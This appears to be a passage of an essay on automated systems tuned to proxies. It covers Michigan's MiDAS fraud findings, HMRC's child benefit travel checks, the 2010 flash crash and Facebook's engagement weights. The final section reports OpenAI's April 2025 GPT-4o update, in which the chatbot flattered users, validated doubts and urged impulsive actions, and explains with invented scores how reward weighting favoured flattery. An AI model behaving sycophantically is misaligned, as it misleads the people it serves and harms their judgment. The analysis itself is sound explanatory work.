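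The matching was also faulty. Employers reported wages quarterly, but people claimed benefits weekly. When the agency lacked weekly figures, it could divide the quarter's wages evenly across the weeks, a practice called *income spreading*. Suppose someone earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Spreading assigns $600 to every week, so the person appears to have hidden earnings while claiming. Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar error with annual income. In one Michigan case, the agency found that a claimant had earned exactly $733.45 every week for nearly three months. She later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so her case illustrates the method but doesn't prove that its result was wrong.

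GovTech reported that officials would neither confirm nor deny a further problem, with data transferred from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe.

### What the 93% error rate measures

The best-known figure about MiDAS is that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. It comes from a review of some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December. The state re-examined 22,427 determinations and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

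The state then completed a larger review, described in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The review covered 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

| Cases in the larger review | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
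| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Michigan reversed about 70% of these fraud findings. Investigators did better than the computer, but the state still reversed nearly half of the findings in the cases they handled. Investigators may also have received different kinds of cases. The district court noted that staff who decided fraud cases used the same logic trees as MiDAS.

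According to the Talent Investment Agency, most people whose fraud findings were reversed had received benefits they were not owed but had not intended to commit fraud. In other cases, people had not earned the wages in the weeks they claimed. The 93% is therefore an error rate for fraud accusations, and the error rate for overpayments was probably much lower.

### Appeals, lawsuits and the settlement

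Claimants could in principle appeal to the agency, an administrative judge, a state commission and the courts. Someone who had not seen the notice could easily miss the 30-day deadline, and the notices left out the option to appeal late for a good reason. Appeals were also slow. FOX 17 (2016) reported that the backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

Even people who appealed on time could have money taken. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency billed Grant Bauserman $19,910 in December 2014. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015, it accepted that he had been eligible all along, and it later returned his money.

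In that case the court ruled, by four votes to three, that people could sue the state for damages for violating their constitutional right to a fair process. The ruling let the claim proceed, but no trial had established the facts. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,000 people shared it, compared with the roughly 40,000 whom the state had wrongly accused. The settlement covered only people who had to pay, or lost tax refunds, without a chance to be heard (Michigan Public, 2023). The state had separately been refunding $20.8 million after its reviews.

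Officials had more success in federal court, where the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) that two agency supervisors were immune from the claims of the four remaining plaintiffs. The agency had sent notices to all four and offered them an appeal before it took any money, and no earlier case had clearly made that unlawful. The court did not decide whether the notices were adequate.

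The agency stopped using MiDAS to decide fraud cases in August 2015. Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies found by a computer and cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%. But Kohl, a law professor who has represented claimants, wrote in *Automated Stategraft* (2024) that the agency still treated findings as final if people had missed the deadline, and was still taking some people's wages.

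### Missing journeys home in the UK

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but HMRC may not hear from a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday, and some families move abroad and keep claiming. To find them, HMRC asked the Home Office to search its travel data for claimants who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. The fullest account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog.

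The data came from details airlines submit before a flight, so someone who cancelled a trip at short notice could appear to have left. HMRC used only flight records, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry or train had a recorded departure but no recorded return. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes one family who flew from London to France for Easter and took the ferry back. People in Northern Ireland could fly out of Belfast and return across the land border from the Irish Republic.

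HMRC knew that travel data alone could not establish where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax, for signs of continuing UK employment before HMRC contacted claimants. HMRC investigated 4,183 matches from a random sample of 200,000 claimants and found 2,245 people ineligible. The matching wrongly flagged about 1% of the sample, but because only slightly more than 1% were ineligible, just over half of the flags were correct. The PAYE check removed 527 eligible people, raising the share of correct flags to 61%.

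When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it dropped the PAYE check from the start of the process because experienced staff were not yet available and it thought the check too complicated for their temporary replacements. Employees agreed the change at a workshop, without a formal risk assessment. The travel data also changed by accident to cover five years of absences instead of one, and HMRC did not notice until the expansion was under way. Some flags concerned children born after the supposed absence. The pilot's good results therefore came from a different process from the one HMRC used at full scale.

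### How many families were still eligible

HMRC stopped payments to 23,794 claimants between August and October 2025. It did this when it opened each enquiry, and then gave the family a month to prove that they lived in the UK. For trips to most European countries, HMRC sent a 14-page letter with 73 questions, which probably went to the majority of claimants. If a claimant did not reply, HMRC ended the benefit.

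In *Child Benefit*, a written answer to parliament, Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) confirms that dropping the PAYE check had brought in people who should not have been included, and that HMRC realised this in mid-October. By mid-November, HMRC had run a simpler version of the check on the open cases and restored 5,327 payments. The original check might therefore have spared up to about a fifth of the families, though the simpler version was more lenient.

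HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), gave parliament's Treasury Committee updated figures in September. By 27 July, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the claimants as eligible and judged about 9,300 (39%) ineligible, and about 100 cases were still open. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 were eligible. HMRC had earlier said it was "confident that the majority have been suspended correctly", according to Revenuebenefits.

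The true number of ineligible claimants could be lower than 9,300. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported that HMRC treated people as having left the country if they did not answer its letters and calls. HMRC had found claimants ineligible in only 8% of the cases closed by December, but in 41% of those closed by February. HMRC's count of ineligible claimants has since fallen by about 300, as people have asked it to reconsider. HMRC could also have wrongly cleared some ineligible claimants, because it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents.

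### The case for the checks

Marks told the committee that the 2025 checks had protected about £60 million. Fraud and error cost about £270 million a year, 2% of child benefit spending, and unreported moves abroad are a leading cause. HMRC had also considered asking every claimant to reconfirm their eligibility regularly, but thought that checking people with suspicious travel records would inconvenience fewer families. The National Audit Office agreed that the data were useful and urged HMRC not to be deterred from trying new methods, but found that HMRC had stopped payments to more eligible people than necessary. The £60 million is an estimate before costs and depends partly on how many of the people who never replied were ineligible.

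In Michigan, a spokesman told Michigan Public that the agency wanted people to get what they were entitled to while "remaining vigilant in terms of fraud". The state's fund of penalties and interest had grown from about $3 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016. Much of that money may have come from people the agency had wrongly accused, so the growth may not show success against fraud.

### Software faults and decisions about proof

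Better software would have fixed only the first row of this table.

| Source of harm | Michigan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Data and matching | Wages spread over weeks when people may have earned nothing | Missing return journeys and cancelled trips |
| Standard of proof | Silence counted as deliberate fraud | Silence counted as having left the country |
| Timing | Collection could start after 30 days, and in Bauserman's case during his appeal | Payments stopped before families could reply |

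Even with perfect wage data, MiDAS would have labelled an honest mistake as fraud if the person missed the questionnaire. HMRC's travel data was poor, but it could have sent a short letter and kept paying, and most eligible families would then have lost only a little time.

Having people make the decisions did not prevent the harm either. HMRC told the National Audit Office that its staff, not a computer, decided to stop each payment. Michigan's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had advised that MiDAS should only recommend decisions for an examiner to review, but an examiner who must treat a claimant's failure to respond as fraud will reach the same decision as the software. The consultants also urged the agency to end its staff's reluctance to find fraud.

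Agencies have good reason to ask claimants for evidence, since claimants know where they live and what they earned. But an agency that penalises claimants before they answer, or because they have not answered, makes them bear the consequences of its errors.

When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it added ferry and rail records, restored the PAYE check and excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to the Irish Republic. It also shortened the forms and now keeps paying for at least a month while claimants reply, though those who answer neither of its two letters still lose the benefit. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, and almost half of the closed cases involved ineligible claimants. That share may change, because ineligible cases took longer to close in 2025. Marks expects the scheme to save less than the government's forecast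 of £350 million over five years.

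## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Nobody was in charge of the process that disrupted US stock markets on 6 May 2010, whereas in Michigan and at HMRC one agency ran the whole process and could change it. Trading programs belonging to many firms reacted to one another, and between 2:41 and 2:45 pm share prices fell by 5–6%, to 9–10% below where they had opened. Prices recovered most of the loss within about 15 minutes. No news could explain the fall or the recovery. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) report in *The Flash Crash* that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share.

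### A program that followed trading volume

The official account starts in the market for *futures*, contracts whose value follows something else. The *E-mini* is a future on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. One contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that afternoon. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because it gains on the contracts if shares fall.

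A market has good *liquidity* when people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. Even in a liquid market, a very large order can move the price against the trader. Big sellers therefore use *execution algorithms*, which split an order into small pieces and release them over time.

Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their findings on 30 September 2010 in a report listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the main passages in *The Flash Crash*. At 2:32 pm, with prices already volatile and buyers scarce, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The report did not name the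 company, but a source told the Associated Press it was Waddell & Reed, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010).

The program used trading volume as a proxy for liquidity. This is usually reasonable, because a busy market tends to have plenty of buyers. But the program had no price limit that would have stopped it when volume was high and buyers were scarce.

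The proxy failed because much of the volume came from traders who did not hold contracts for long. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade by account to identify 16 *high-frequency traders*, firms that buy and sell all day but hold very little. In the three days before the crash, these firms accounted for about a third of all volume. When such a firm buys from a large seller, it soon wants to sell again. If few investors want to keep the contract, the next buyer is likely to be another high-frequency trader that also wants to resell it. Each resale adds to the volume without bringing in anyone who will hold the contract. CFTC and SEC staff found that in 14 seconds just before the low, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

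In this invented example, 10,000 contracts a minute change hands for reasons unrelated to the program. Each contract the program sells changes hands ten times within the same minute, including the program's own sale. Investors who intend to keep their contracts will buy at most 1,000 a minute from the program at the going price.

| Minute | Program sells | Total volume | Lasting investors buy | Fast traders' accumulated stock |
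|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 19,000 | 900 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,710 | 27,100 | 1,000 | 710 |
| 3 | 2,439 | 34,390 | 1,000 | 2,149 |
| 4 | 3,095 | 40,950 | 1,000 | 4,244 |
| 5 | 3,686 | 46,860 | 1,000 | 6,930 |

In the example, volume more than doubles and the program's sales quadruple, but long-term investors buy hardly any more than at the start. On 6 May and the three days before it, the combined holdings of the high-frequency traders and the smaller market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts. Their holdings in the example would pass that level in the fifth minute, and the price would have to fall until somebody else was willing to buy.

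This feedback loop gets stronger the more often contracts change hands. If each contract changes hands ten times, every 100 contracts the program sells add 1,000 to the volume, which leads it to sell 90 more in the next minute. Its sales would eventually level off at 9,000 a minute. If each contract changes hands more than about 11 times (1 ÷ 0.09), sales would keep growing until the order was complete.

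### The five-second pause

The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45:28. At that moment, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then stopped trading for five seconds.

The safeguard is meant to interrupt a cascade of *stop orders*, which are instructions to sell once the price has dropped to a chosen level. When one stop order pushes the price down, it can set off the next. The exchange's computer halts trading if waiting stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points. People can still enter, change or cancel orders during the halt. An auction then sets a new starting price, as at the beginning of the day.

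The pause stopped sellers from pushing the price down one trade at a time and gave buyers a moment to come in before the next trade. Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise. The pause seems to have worked by bringing back buyers. It probably had little effect on the sell program, which still had nearly a minute of very heavy trading in its calculation and kept selling.

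Aldrich and colleagues raise another possibility, that traders withdrew because they could not trust the price data and returned when they could tell which prices were stale. As the crash began, reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, were reaching the market later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to be labelled as delayed, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. But frantic trading could equally have caused the delays, and the researchers call this part of their work preliminary.

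Trading in individual shares had no pause like the one in futures, and many shares reached their worst prices after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. For some sell orders, the only bids available were *stub quotes*, placeholder offers to buy at about a penny that nobody expected to be used.

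### Whether the sale was large enough

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, disputed the official account the day after it appeared. It noted that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and that the fund made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. Waddell & Reed had made the same argument, saying trades of this size "normally are absorbed easily", according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some traders were also unconvinced by the regulators.

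These percentages have the same weakness as the program's proxy, because they count a contract again each time fast traders resell it. The 9% rule would also produce a low share when volume is rising, since the program based its sales on the previous minute's volume. In the table above, the program follows the rule exactly but makes only 4.7% of the sales in the first minute and 7.9% in the fifth. Comparing the sale with the number of contracts people were willing to hold is more informative. During the fall, investors reducing their positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors building positions bought, several times the number that intermediaries would hold. Other traders bought most of the excess, and many of them were probably selling shares or SPY at the same time, which would have spread the fall from futures to the stock market.

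In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) give a theoretical reason why a sale of 1.3% of volume could matter. They argue that big orders are normally a much smaller share of volume in very active markets. By their rule, if one market is eight times as active as another, an order with a quarter of the share of volume is just as unusual in the more active market. By this measure, the 2010 sale was an extreme outlier that could have caused a large fall, and executing it quickly would have made the temporary part of the fall worse. Kyle also co-wrote the study of the E-mini trading records, and the official report drew on an early version of that study, so the three sources are not independent.

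CME Group's point that the fund sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising is harder to answer. From the figures given, the program sold 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the low and the other 40,000 in roughly the next seven. If the selling alone had been enough to push prices down, the faster selling after the low should have kept them down. The supply of buyers must have mattered at least as much as the selling.

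One explanation for the missing buyers is a breakdown in *arbitrage*, which means buying something in one market and selling its equivalent in another where the price is higher. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) explains that arbitrage normally connects a large seller of E-minis to buyers of SPY and of the shares themselves. Without it, the seller can reach only the buyers in its own market. Seconds before prices collapsed, unusually large price gaps opened between markets, both for the S&P 500 and for the 31 stocks that crashed hardest. *The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) calls this evidence suggestive. The gaps show that the links between markets had weakened before the steepest fall, but whatever drove away the arbitrageurs may also have driven away other buyers.

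Researchers have also disagreed about how the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never placed an order that would trade immediately, and so waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen obtained data from Waddell & Reed and found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available.

### The prosecution of Navinder Sarao

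In April 2015, the US government accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, of contributing to the crash by *spoofing*, or trying to move the price by placing orders he intended to cancel. A large volume of sell orders can make other traders expect a fall. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, according to his lawyers at Dechert (2020). He had already spent four months in jail, and in January 2020 a judge added only a year of home detention because he had helped identify other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

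Sarao's plea established that he placed deceptive orders, but not that they caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues tested the link with the full record of E-mini orders, timed to the millisecond. Sell orders did pile up in the hour before the crash, as the charges implied, but only at prices far from the current one. On the days they sampled, imbalances between buy and sell orders that far from the current price had almost no relationship with later prices. Aldrich and colleagues concluded that it was "highly unlikely" that Sarao's spoofing caused the crash and that the regulators' original explanation fitted the data. They could not rule out that some algorithms were tracking those distant orders and withdrew because of them.

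The timing also fits poorly with the prosecution's theory. Slashdot's *Whatever Happened to the 'Flash Crash' Trader?* relays a journalist's account that Sarao logged off at 2:40 pm New York time, a minute before the steepest part of the fall. His orders could still have discouraged buyers earlier. When the charges became public, CME Group (2015) repeated its view that the futures market had not caused the crash.

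The trigger therefore remains in dispute. The fund's sale is the best-supported candidate, but any explanation must also include the weakness of the market beforehand. There is much less disagreement about why the fall was so steep. Hardly any buy orders were left, and the firms that usually buy from sellers and hold until other buyers appear would not hold more. Keeping spare capacity for a rare surge of selling is expensive, so these firms keep too little, much as IndiGo kept too few spare pilots. It is less certain how much the volume loop added, because outsiders do not know the rules the other algorithms followed.

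### Pauses and price bands

The fund's program sold as instructed. High-frequency traders did not significantly change their trading pattern while prices fell, and their rapid sale of about 2,000 contracts just before the pause fitted their usual practice of reducing their holdings quickly. CME Group said that its own safeguards had "operated as designed". Testing any of these systems alone might well have found nothing wrong. By contrast, when the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in 2012 after a faulty software installation, the error was in its own systems and it could have found it there.

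The remedies therefore mostly applied to whole markets. Exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 of the most extreme trades, which protected people who had sold good shares for pennies but not those who had sold at just under 60% below the earlier price. A pilot scheme that began in 2010 halted trading in an S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. CME Group urged regulators to go further by setting common price limits for shares and futures, and by setting rules in advance for cancelling trades. The SEC banned stub quotes in November 2010.

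A halt of this kind starts only after a bad trade, whereas *price bands*, which US exchanges introduced in 2013, block the trade itself. Each stock may trade only within a set percentage of its average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company the limit is usually 5%, so a stock that has averaged $40 cannot trade below $38. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

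Price bands would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture, but they do not supply buyers, and a pause in one market can stop the arbitrage that links it to others. Aldrich and colleagues could not tell whether the five-second halt was related to the relabelling of late trade reports, so they called for more research on how exchanges coordinate pauses and how pauses affect data feeds.

Similar sudden moves have since occurred outside the stock market, in US government bonds on 15 October 2014 and in the pound on 7 October 2016. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such events may be part of a "new normal" in automated markets. Currencies are especially hard to protect with a trading pause, because they trade in many places and no single exchange can halt all the trading.

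## News feeds and chatbots tuned on user reactions

Facebook and OpenAI both tuned their systems to people's immediate reactions, and both had test results that looked good. Facebook could change its news feed ranking whenever it liked, but it gave angry reactions extra weight from 2017 until 2020. OpenAI took only days to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users.

### How a feed ranks posts

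A feed has far more posts available than anyone will read, so software first cuts them to a few hundred. A learned model then estimates the chance that the user will like, comment on or share each one, mostly from how similar people responded to similar posts. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay from 2023, describes how Facebook combined these estimates:

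*score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …, adjusted for how close the user is to the poster*

Each *p* is the predicted chance of one type of interaction, and each *w* is the number of points that interaction earns. The model learns to predict these chances from data, but employees choose the points. The feed shows the highest-scoring posts first, with some adjustments, such as stopping one person's posts from filling the screen.

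Platforms also want people to be satisfied and to keep coming back for years, but they cannot trace those outcomes to any single ranking decision. They learn within seconds whether someone clicked on a post, so engagement is a convenient proxy for satisfaction, much as cost was for medical need.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour friends and family over publishers and give priority to posts that prompt "back-and-forth discussion in the comments". Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting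 with others. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

Facebook also had a business reason, which it publicised less. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz (2021), describes internal documents showing that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017 and that staff feared people might eventually leave. The documents also give the weights: one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. Multipliers then raised or lowered the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

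Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful, according to the television station KVIA. Respondents cared more about whom they were interacting with than about the type of interaction. That supports the multipliers for friends better than it supports counting a comment as 30 likes.

In an invented example, two equally close friends post on the same day. One shares a photo of her garden and the other picks a fight about politics. The table shows the responses the model predicts for every 1,000 people who see each post.

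| Interaction | Points each | Garden photo | Points | Political quarrel | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4 | 20 | 6 | 30 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1 | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| Total | | | 80 | | 186 |

The photo gets five times as many likes, but the quarrel scores more than twice as high and appears first. Most of the quarrel's points come from comments, which the formula scores the same whether the writer is delighted or furious. With these numbers, the quarrel ranks first whenever a comment is worth more than 3.5 likes.

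The publisher BuzzFeed had a similar experience when its post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. Its chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook in autumn 2018 that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform", while self-care articles and animal stories struggled. BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the ranking change, so he had an interest in criticising it, but Facebook's own data scientists cited his complaint in a memo about the ranking's side effects.

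### What Facebook's staff found

The change partly achieved its purpose. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Users found posts from close friends more meaningful, and those posts were more trustworthy. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

Publishers and politicians adapted to the weights, which created a feedback loop. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, though parties may prefer to blame Facebook for their own campaigning. Nieman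 Lab (2021) describes another 2019 report, which found that the new ranking had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns.

Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook staff suspected early on that rewarding emoji reactions would favour controversial posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, "toxic" political posts and low-quality news. Zuckerberg had encouraged a user to click the angry emoji to show dislike, although this made Facebook show more posts of the same kind.

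Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Washington Post's headline implied Facebook had singled out anger, when all five new emojis had the same weight. The angry emoji's overall effect is also easy to exaggerate. According to a 2020 document, people clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, those clicks added up to about 2 billion points, against 63 billion from likes. The weight could matter a great deal for the posts that attracted most of the anger, but the points for comments probably did more to favour quarrels.

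### Slow corrections

Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction from five likes to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two likes each. Company data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on Facebook did not change.

Under the September 2020 weights, the garden photo in the example would score 68 if all its reactions were "love", and the quarrel would score 156 if all its reactions were angry. The quarrel still scores much higher if a comment is worth 30 points. Facebook also cut the weight of reshares in 2020, but comments kept a high weight for at least the first half of that year. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests that these cuts may have backfired by making comments even more important, because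 divisive posts reliably attract them. The leaked documents include little later material that could settle this.

Facebook's second way to limit harmful posts was to reduce their scores. An average post scored a few hundred points, but there was no upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion. In 2019, a data scientist discovered that a post with a score that high would stay at the top of the feed even if Facebook halved its score.

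Managers resisted some larger fixes because they judged the fixes by the measure that had caused the trouble. In early 2020 Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts based on how well it predicted they would do further down a chain of reshares, after tests showed that removing the boost reduced false content. Staff then proposed extending the fix to other topics. According to a memo by the team's leader, Anna Stepanov, Zuckerberg was willing to test the extension but not to launch it if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions".

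The angry emoji fix didn't reduce how much people used Facebook, but other fixes did. In early 2021 the company trained a model to demote posts that users had rated "bad for the world". The first version worked, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook used a weaker one.

### The company's reply

Clegg (2021) replied for Facebook in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, saying the newspaper had cherry-picked quotations from leaked material to make hard questions look simple. He said the company did not ignore inconvenient research, and that the drawbacks of some proposed fixes outweighed their benefits. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, said partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

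Clegg's point about selection is fair, since the leaked documents are a partial record and often come from staff whose job was to find problems. But he did not dispute the weights or the findings about angry content. Stone answered a broader claim than Facebook's researchers had made. They wrote that the ranking rewarded outrage, which could be true even if most political hostility has other causes. Facebook's *Investments to Fight Polarization* (2020) is harder to defend, because it listed the 2018 change among the company's measures against polarisation a year after the company's own researchers had reported the complaints from political parties.

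### Experiments on engagement ranking

Outside researchers could not test Facebook's 2018 weights, but several teams have run experiments on Twitter, now called X, which also ranks posts by predicted engagement. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order. The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary).

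| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet picked by Twitter's algorithm would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The algorithm's political tweets also made readers feel worse about the other side. Readers wanted these tweets less than the chronological ones, although Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform.

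Ranking posts by what people say they want would not solve everything. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets this way, the selection was less angry, but mainly because it included fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The study also covered only a single moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. It may understate the algorithm's influence, because people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and the chronological selection then includes those accounts too.

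Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested whether such posts change people's attitudes by studying 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which flagged political posts expressing several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. For a week, the extension moved these posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others', while control groups saw their usual feeds.

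People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more ended it about 2.5 degrees cooler. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect to roughly three years of change in American attitudes, but the estimates are imprecise, and the warming effect could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4 degrees. Anger changed by about five points out of 100 while people were reading but did not differ significantly in the survey afterwards. Engagement did not change significantly either, though the study could have missed a small loss. This fits Facebook's experience after it stopped counting angry reactions.

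This experiment changed the amount of hostile content directly, so it does not show how much ranking by engagement increases that content. In the same data, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. X's feed may therefore increase hostility partly by showing more political posts of every kind.

In summer 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested X's whole feed algorithm by randomly assigning 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Neither switching the algorithm on nor off had a significant effect on hostility between parties or on which party people supported. But among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events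 about 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off for people who had been using it did not move their opinions back.

The likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then kept appearing in the chronological feed. This may also help explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no political effects from switching the algorithm off.

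The two X experiments are compatible. Piccardi's team removed about 91% of the hostile posts people would have seen, which probably changed the amount of hostility in their feeds much more than switching between feeds did. Together with Milli's audit, the experiments are good evidence that engagement ranking can select angrier posts and that large changes in hostile content can slightly affect people's feelings. They do not show that engagement ranking has made Americans dislike each other more.

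All these experiments also miss the effect that most worried Facebook's researchers, which is that political parties may write nastier posts because the ranking rewards them. People in both the treatment and control groups can see those posts, so comparing the groups will not reveal the harm. A null result therefore cannot rule out an effect on politics as a whole. The internal documents suggest such an effect but are not enough to measure its size.

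### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Chatbots learn from weighted reactions too. A developer first trains a language model on a large body of text, then on examples of good answers. In the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model writes responses to many prompts, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. As with a feed, the model's behaviour depends on what the signals measure and how much weight each one gets.

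On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the most widely used model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. A user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that it called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two post-mortems, adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI did not give a count of people harmed.

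The update included a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down often identifies a bad answer, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, including changes to memory and training data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

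Invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan, and the model could answer candidly or with flattery.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward signal | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Predicted approval from users | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total if approval counts for 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total if approval counts for 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one once approval makes up more than a third of the total score. Suppose approval's share starts at 10%, and three separate changes each add ten percentage points. When each change is tested alone, the candid answer still scores higher. Together, they raise approval's share to 40%, and training begins to favour flattery.

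### Good test results and uneasy testers

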